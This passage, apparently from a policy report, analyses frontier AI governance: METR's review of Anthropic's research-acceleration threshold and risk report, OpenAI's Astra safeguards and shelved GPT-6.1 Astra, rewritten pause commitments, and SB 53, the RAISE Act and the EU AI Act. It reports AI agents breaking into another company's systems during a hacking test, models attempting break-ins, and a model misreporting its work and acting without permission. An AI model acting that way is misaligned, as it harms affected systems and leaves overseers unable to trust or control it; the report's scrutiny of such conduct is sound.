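| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, which would exaggerate the later gain. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

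Access to unreleased models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider using only public releases could conclude that little had changed apart from one unusually large jump.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

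The writer nostalgebraist raised a serious objection to that attribution in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed one similar change of pace, in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was getting the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

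METR's answer may be in the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid releasing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent the public from testing the most disputed part of the finding. The policy's standard is fairly low, since automation only has to be a *plausible* cause of much of the doubling. The objection makes the cause uncertain, but it doesn't make METR's explanation implausible.

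Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She read the public report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Others could use the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 to argue that it had or that it had not.

The measurement has at least improved. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. That report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

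### Met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks, in documents for its planned share sale. On 26 October 2026 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based that judgment on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

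In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go.

The words "or expect" made the earlier warning possible. Benchmark scores show how productive research was some months earlier, when engineers were building the models, so a company that waited for them would always act late. A definition based only on observed progress would have been easier to verify, but it would have allowed Anthropic to keep reporting that it had not met the threshold.

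The same words make the announcement hard to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also redacted forecasts for future models that METR had seen. A company with such a broad clause could declare a threshold met early out of caution, or delay the declaration by forecasting slower progress, and outsiders would have little basis for objecting to either.

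Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this level include more ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic has a firm duty to delay only in narrower circumstances, for example if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

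The policy also requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met without naming a current model that crosses it. On a literal reading, its next risk report might therefore not need outside review.

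## How developers judge whether safeguards are adequate

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describe "good enough" in different words, and none sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk.

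| Framework | What the developer must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Protections at least as strong as its existing ones at the chemical and biological thresholds, and a regular report arguing how much risk remains | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff |
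| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level | A governance body inside the company, which must find the argument adequate |

All of these people work for the company whose model is at stake, although a committee of OpenAI's board oversees its process.

The chair of the Geneva talks removed "adequate" from his draft because he thought it ambiguous. AI developers still use similar words, and outsiders find them hard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the framework's measures against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

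### GPT-6 Astra, from requirement to release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its requirement for sufficient safeguards to a difficult case. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, some of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI also suspected that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

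OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It also expanded its monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. When it released Astra, OpenAI explained that the model also had to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone inside the company could use it.

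The evidence for release is in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI wanted to prevent hackers from misusing the model, and to prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. It compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems when its assigned task was extremely hard | 56% | 0% |

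Astra is clearly better, but the figures don't establish whether the remaining risk is "sufficiently" small. If each disguised request has an 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries ten unrelated ones has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may differ because attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other protections, including filters, checks on suspicious accounts and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Nor does finding zero break-in attempts mean the true rate is zero, since even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a rate of about 3 per cent. OpenAI also ran the break-in tests without its normal safeguards, so they measure the model's inclinations rather than the danger to customers.

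On 1 September, 25 days after first determining that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Outside testers tried to break the safeguards, but the framework did not require any of them to approve the release.

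### What a safety case adds

A developer can make its reasoning easier to check by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as an organised argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases.

The owner of a lift might claim that it won't fall, and support this with two smaller claims: that the cables can carry several times the maximum load, and that a brake will stop the car if they snap. She then gives evidence for each, such as an engineer's test of the brake. An inspector who doubts the conclusion can challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the engineer may have tested the brake with nobody in the lift.

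*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing "unacceptable risk", which replaces one undefined term with another. Lift inspectors can use accepted limits developed over years of accidents and inspections. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, so besides deciding how much risk is acceptable, they have to judge which dangers to include, how far to trust each test and how to combine the results.

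Anthropic began practising such assessments in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It rated the risk as very low but "not fully negligible", and was published with reviews by others at the company and by METR.

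Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, divides a similar argument into eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, and its own headings grade how much each can show:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Experience with adversarially designed training makes it "somewhat unlikely".
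- The training of these particular models makes it "somewhat unlikely" too.
- The company's assessment of their alignment makes it "unlikely".

None of the four arguments is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate of hidden misalignment, and each argument halves the odds. If the arguments are independent, the probability falls to about 6 per cent. But they may share an assumption, for instance that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in its earlier models. In the worst case, all four together lower the odds no more than one would, and the probability is still 33 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but an outsider who accepts every piece of Anthropic's evidence could still reject "very unlikely".

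OpenAI wants similar documents earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The proposed procedure is more specific than the standard. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

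Giving every reviewer a veto resembles the consensus rule in Geneva, except that an unresolved disagreement blocks the training run rather than a new restriction. But the reviewers are employees, and OpenAI can change the guidelines whenever it likes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the case for that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree with the rating but not with Anthropic's reasons for it. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate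 for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, the safety case weakens with each more capable model, even when the safeguards stay the same. Two weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which implied that limited ability might not be a reason for reassurance for long.

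METR's staff had also read examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version. These made them think that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. It then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but for most of a year it had judged its safeguards adequate when they were not fully in place.

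METR's review has limits of its own. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But if a company does block a review, the public may never learn about it.

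The November assessment of research speed had different terms, which let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also had much greater access for this assessment, but because of Anthropic's redactions, the public sees mostly METR's conclusions. The lightweight review covers a limited set of documents but gives METR's full reasoning about them.

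### Outside reviewers with access but no authority

Developers initially treated outside review more as an aim than a requirement. In an early comparison of three developers' policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three set conditions for halting work if safeguards were insufficient, but expressed only an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

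In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and urged other developers to do the same. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors may work alongside a bank's staff. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would host assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

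Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also doubted METR's independence. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

The objection about independence looks weaker after October, when METR published sharp criticism of Anthropic despite those ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer. An embedded evaluator works by invitation and, unlike a bank supervisor, can't rely on the law if the company refuses to cooperate. She can find out more than an outsider and perhaps publish it, but she can't stop a release.

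More authority would not solve everything, though. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI companies before there is anything definite to audit. Accountants check a company's books against accepted rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards together. On this view, Anthropic's redactions matter even if METR's private judgement was right, because they withhold evidence that other researchers might use.

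### The model OpenAI did not release

An open-ended standard can still stop a company from releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, the day it published its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

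The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing hard tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

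Comparing the model with its predecessor probably made the decision easier, because a company can test whether a new model deceives people more often than the last one, while nobody can calculate whether a risk is "sufficiently" small. This comparison would be too weak as a permanent standard, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same rate of deception. It is useful mainly as a minimum requirement, much like the minimum meaning that Crootof wanted for human control.

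It is less clear which promise OpenAI was keeping. The April 2025 framework covers severe harm, and a model that exaggerates what it has done is usually a lesser problem. But in August OpenAI had concluded that it needed to go beyond that framework, and had begun to require "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently failed this newer standard, which is even less specific.

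OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want software that misreports its work, and another incident would have embarrassed a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The loss was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra already existed and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Even so, OpenAI gave up its most capable model yet within weeks of the planned launch, based on internal tests that no outsider could have forced it to publish. This suggests that open wording doesn't always let a company do what it wants.

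### How companies rewrote their promises

Developers have also changed what they promised. Anthropic's commitment to pause went through three stages:

- September 2023: Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, in wording that PC Gamer later quoted. It allowed for loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.
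- October 2024: Anthropic kept the commitment but added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Its own contribution to the risk would then be small.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic dropped the general commitment and kept only its narrower duty to delay.

In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic attributed the last change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years of experience had shown it the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted more transparency and accountability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside review. METR's October review is the kind of scrutiny the policy was meant to encourage. The company therefore gave the public more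 information about its safeguards while promising less about what it would do if they fell short.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Critics recalled employees describing the policy as binding. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors did not follow similar rules.

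The defenders are right about the text, and they have a reasonable argument about consequences, since a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. But competition was the most predictable reason a company would want to break a promise to pause. If competition also justifies withdrawing the promise, the promise would only ever have held when the company had little to lose by keeping it.

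OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Under its first framework, published in December 2023, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. On 15 April 2025 it replaced this limit with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) took this to mean OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

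The first part of the change changes little in practice, because the old rule already let OpenAI release a very capable model if it judged the safeguards strong enough. The clause on competitors is a more important loosening, though OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Experts were divided, and several commended OpenAI for publishing an updated framework at all.

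Both companies' clauses rest on the same reasoning. Once a careless developer has released a model that can help people make a dangerous virus, a second such model adds little danger, because anyone who wants the help can already get it. Each later developer can truthfully make the same argument, so the least careful company ends up setting the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because safeguards that are stronger than a careless rival's may still be weak.

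### Why a company's standard can slip

A government that dislikes a proposed weapons rule has to object to it in front of other governments, but a developer that finds its own rule inconvenient can interpret "sufficient" loosely, accept weaker evidence or amend the text without anyone's consent. The developer also has a reason to do so, because a strict standard immediately slows the company down and loses it customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Its standard is therefore more likely to weaken than to produce a deadlock.

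The rewritten commitments fit this explanation best. Both companies loosened their rules on their own authority, and both cited competitors. Publishing the changes let critics object but not reverse them.

METR's October review supports the explanation only in part. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk, which a company trying to flatter itself would be unlikely to do, and it let METR publish its criticism in full. But the standard of evidence seems too low, because Anthropic could base its conclusion on an argument that METR found far from adequate, and could continue without improving it.

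The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against a simple prediction that developers' standards will decline. OpenAI tightened its requirements in August, within weeks of a serious incident, and the new requirements stopped a model in September. In November the company was still reporting, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A developer that is free to weaken its own standard can also strengthen it much faster than 128 governments could, given that diplomats in Geneva have spent years on a single verb. This case can't show whether OpenAI would keep the stricter requirements if a rival were ahead and no replacement were close.

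Two developers can also reach opposite conclusions from similar worries, and each can act without the other's agreement. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work, a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By late September, according to Cotra, Anthropic had reported slowing some of its training as well.

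## How laws define the same terms

A developer's leaders can loosen their own definition of "sufficient" safeguards, but they can't amend a statute. Legislators who define the term have to decide how much of the definition to fix in advance and how much to leave to whoever applies the law.

### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, legislators do this before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed, leaves it to a court afterwards.

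A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study roads and accidents first. A standard takes more work to follow and enforce, because every driver has to guess what a judge would think and every judge has to consider the question again. The choice therefore depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour each time someone applies it, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 4 hours each time. The rule saves time overall after 30 uses. If technology makes the rule obsolete every year, it needs more than 30 uses a year to be worth writing.

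Simple rules also draw the line in the wrong place for some cases. A limit of 100 km/h forbids 105 on an empty motorway and permits 95 in fog. Kaplow treats this as a problem of simplicity, separate from timing, since legislators could write a longer rule in advance with different limits for fog and ice. A standard fails when people misjudge what a court will decide and take too little or too much care. A standard also lets a company exploit what it knows and the court doesn't, for instance by exaggerating the cost of a safeguard.

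Frontier AI seems better suited to standards than to precise rules, because a few developers release a modest number of models and the technology changes quickly. But courts decide what was unreasonable after the harm is done, which is of little use if the harm is an engineered pandemic. Legislators have mostly combined the two, using a numerical threshold to define which developers the law covers and an open term to define what those developers must do.

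### California puts a number on harm

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the core of the definition, a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than $1 billion in property damage also qualifies. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

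- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

In the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm figures apply to all three of the other criteria, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as a fourth alternative. A model that could escape its developer's control without risking harm on that scale therefore poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

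The figures specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill 51 people, a developer still has to decide whether that risk is "material". The laser protocol's numerical definition of blindness left a similar gap because it did not settle the designers' purpose. The word "meaningful", which diplomats gave up in Geneva, has also reappeared in California. If a person approves every step of a model's hacking operation without reading any of them, lawyers could argue about whether the oversight was "meaningful", as they could about the person at the fire button.

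Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, including the framework, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

The framework has to explain how the company sets its capability thresholds and reviews the "adequacy of mitigations". The company, not California, sets the thresholds and defines what is adequate. If the company ignores its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but the company can still replace it with a weaker one by rewriting the framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

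*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports an early test of SB 53, in which the state concluded that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the law's computing threshold for leaving the incident out. But the definition of an incident may have been enough to exclude it, even with a lower computing threshold. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm mostly has to be catastrophic in scale. The break-in at a software company met neither condition. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour and requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time, so it is doubtful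 that this category applied either.

The attorney general could still pursue the company under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

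### New York drops its safeguard duty

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further by requiring large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barring them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. These requirements were close to the conditional promise companies had made in Seoul, except that the state could take a company to court over whether a risk was unreasonable.

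Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature had agreed to change it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the ban on deployment rather than defining "unreasonable", and replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. The safeguard duty now mainly requires a company to publish and follow a framework that, according to the law firm Davis Polk, explains how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

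The amendments also changed which companies are covered. The first version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. The final version uses California's definition of a frontier model and, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a revenue threshold of $500 million.

Unlike California's law, New York's still gives its enforcer, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write rules. The department could require, for example, that a framework specify how a company measures uplift, and the legislature wouldn't have to vote again. In Kaplow's terms, New York has passed a standard and appointed an agency that can turn parts of it into rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Enforcement does not begin until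 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Three states use similar wording, so an early interpretation in California could influence the others. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to have consequences well beyond the United States.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

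The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the model's wide reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and is much broader than California's.

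High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This relative definition doesn't go out of date, but a model can stop meeting it because rival models have improved, even though it is as dangerous as before.

Nobody can apply a definition like that just by reading it, so the act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The developer can try to prove otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

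Developers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The act does not specify how low the remaining risk has to be. Developers can turn to the Code of Practice of July 2025 for that, which is a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Under the code, a company must write its risk acceptance criteria in advance. It divides each risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen the safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model. It must always cover four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear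 weapons.

The margin could change a decision. In Anthropic's uplift trial of May 2025, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the comparison group, below the company's threshold of 2.8. If Anthropic had also promised a margin of 0.5, the result would have counted as above the threshold. The company would still have chosen both numbers, but it would have had to justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which is free to disagree.

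| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Training operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Who interprets the term | The developer, then the attorney general and courts | The developer, then the Department of Financial Services, attorney general and courts | The developer, then the Commission and EU courts |
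| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | A subpoena to OpenAI, in a broader investigation | None, as the law is not yet in force | Formal investigations reportedly planned |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since 2 August 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month.

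### How a precise line goes out of date

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26, and 30,000 such chips would need about three months. Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

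President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, used the same threshold in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses that threshold.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer confirmed that the worry was justified, disclosing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds a quotation that many "used considerably less". California counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, but this makes no difference here because McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's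 figures already include the later stages.

SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic in part. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and a reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed it. If one of them does, Anthropic still has to publish a framework and follow it. Only the duties that attach to individual models lapse. Anthropic can release a Claude model below the threshold without a transparency report, and any harm that model causes is not a critical safety incident under the law. The amended RAISE Act has the same weakness because it covers the same models.

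A model trained with considerably fewer than 10^26 operations may still have taken more than 10^25, so the European presumption probably covers most of these models, and the Commission can designate the rest. General consumer protection law has no computing threshold. The $500 million revenue threshold also remains, but it depends on a company's revenue and can't separate the company's dangerous models from its harmless ones.

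Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for American regulation since June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report of McCandlish's remarks. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently. Companies rarely ask for rules that affect them more than most of their rivals, which makes the proposal more credible, although it would add little work for Anthropic, which already publishes most of what SB 53 requires.

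In the normal year of Anthropic's own example, developers learn to use computing power three times as efficiently. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be built with 10^25, the lower line, in about 25 months. In the accelerated version of the example, methods improve 27-fold in a year, and the same drop takes just over eight months. A legislature would have trouble keeping up by passing a new number each time. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them. The Commission can amend the European line itself, and the act lists better algorithms as a reason to do so.

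backslashN is more worried about proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might soon need only a small one.

Kaplan's article also discusses pretraining loss, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a month earlier. This loss records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power, so a limit based on it should stay useful longer than one based on a count of operations. But loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to solve scientific problems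 and write code. A developer could therefore produce a much more dangerous model without changing the loss. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks that any limit would have to make up for.

### An unpublished threshold in Washington

The federal government took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

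The order applies to "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA), working with other agencies, sets the threshold for that category through "a classified benchmarking process" (quoted in Just Security) that measures hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

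The NSA's threshold may be very precise, perhaps a score on a fixed set of hacking tasks. But a developer who hasn't seen the benchmark can't follow it in advance. She learns what it required only when an official applies it, so for her the secret threshold works like a standard rather than a rule. The category is also narrow, because a model that could coach someone through making a biological virus might do badly on hacking tests and fall outside it.

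The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, and the public did not regain access until 1 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

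*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports from two people familiar with the matter that the administration had begun to choose which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The denial may be literally true, since a request isn't a licence, but OpenAI had a strong reason to grant a request because it had just seen a competitor lose its best products.

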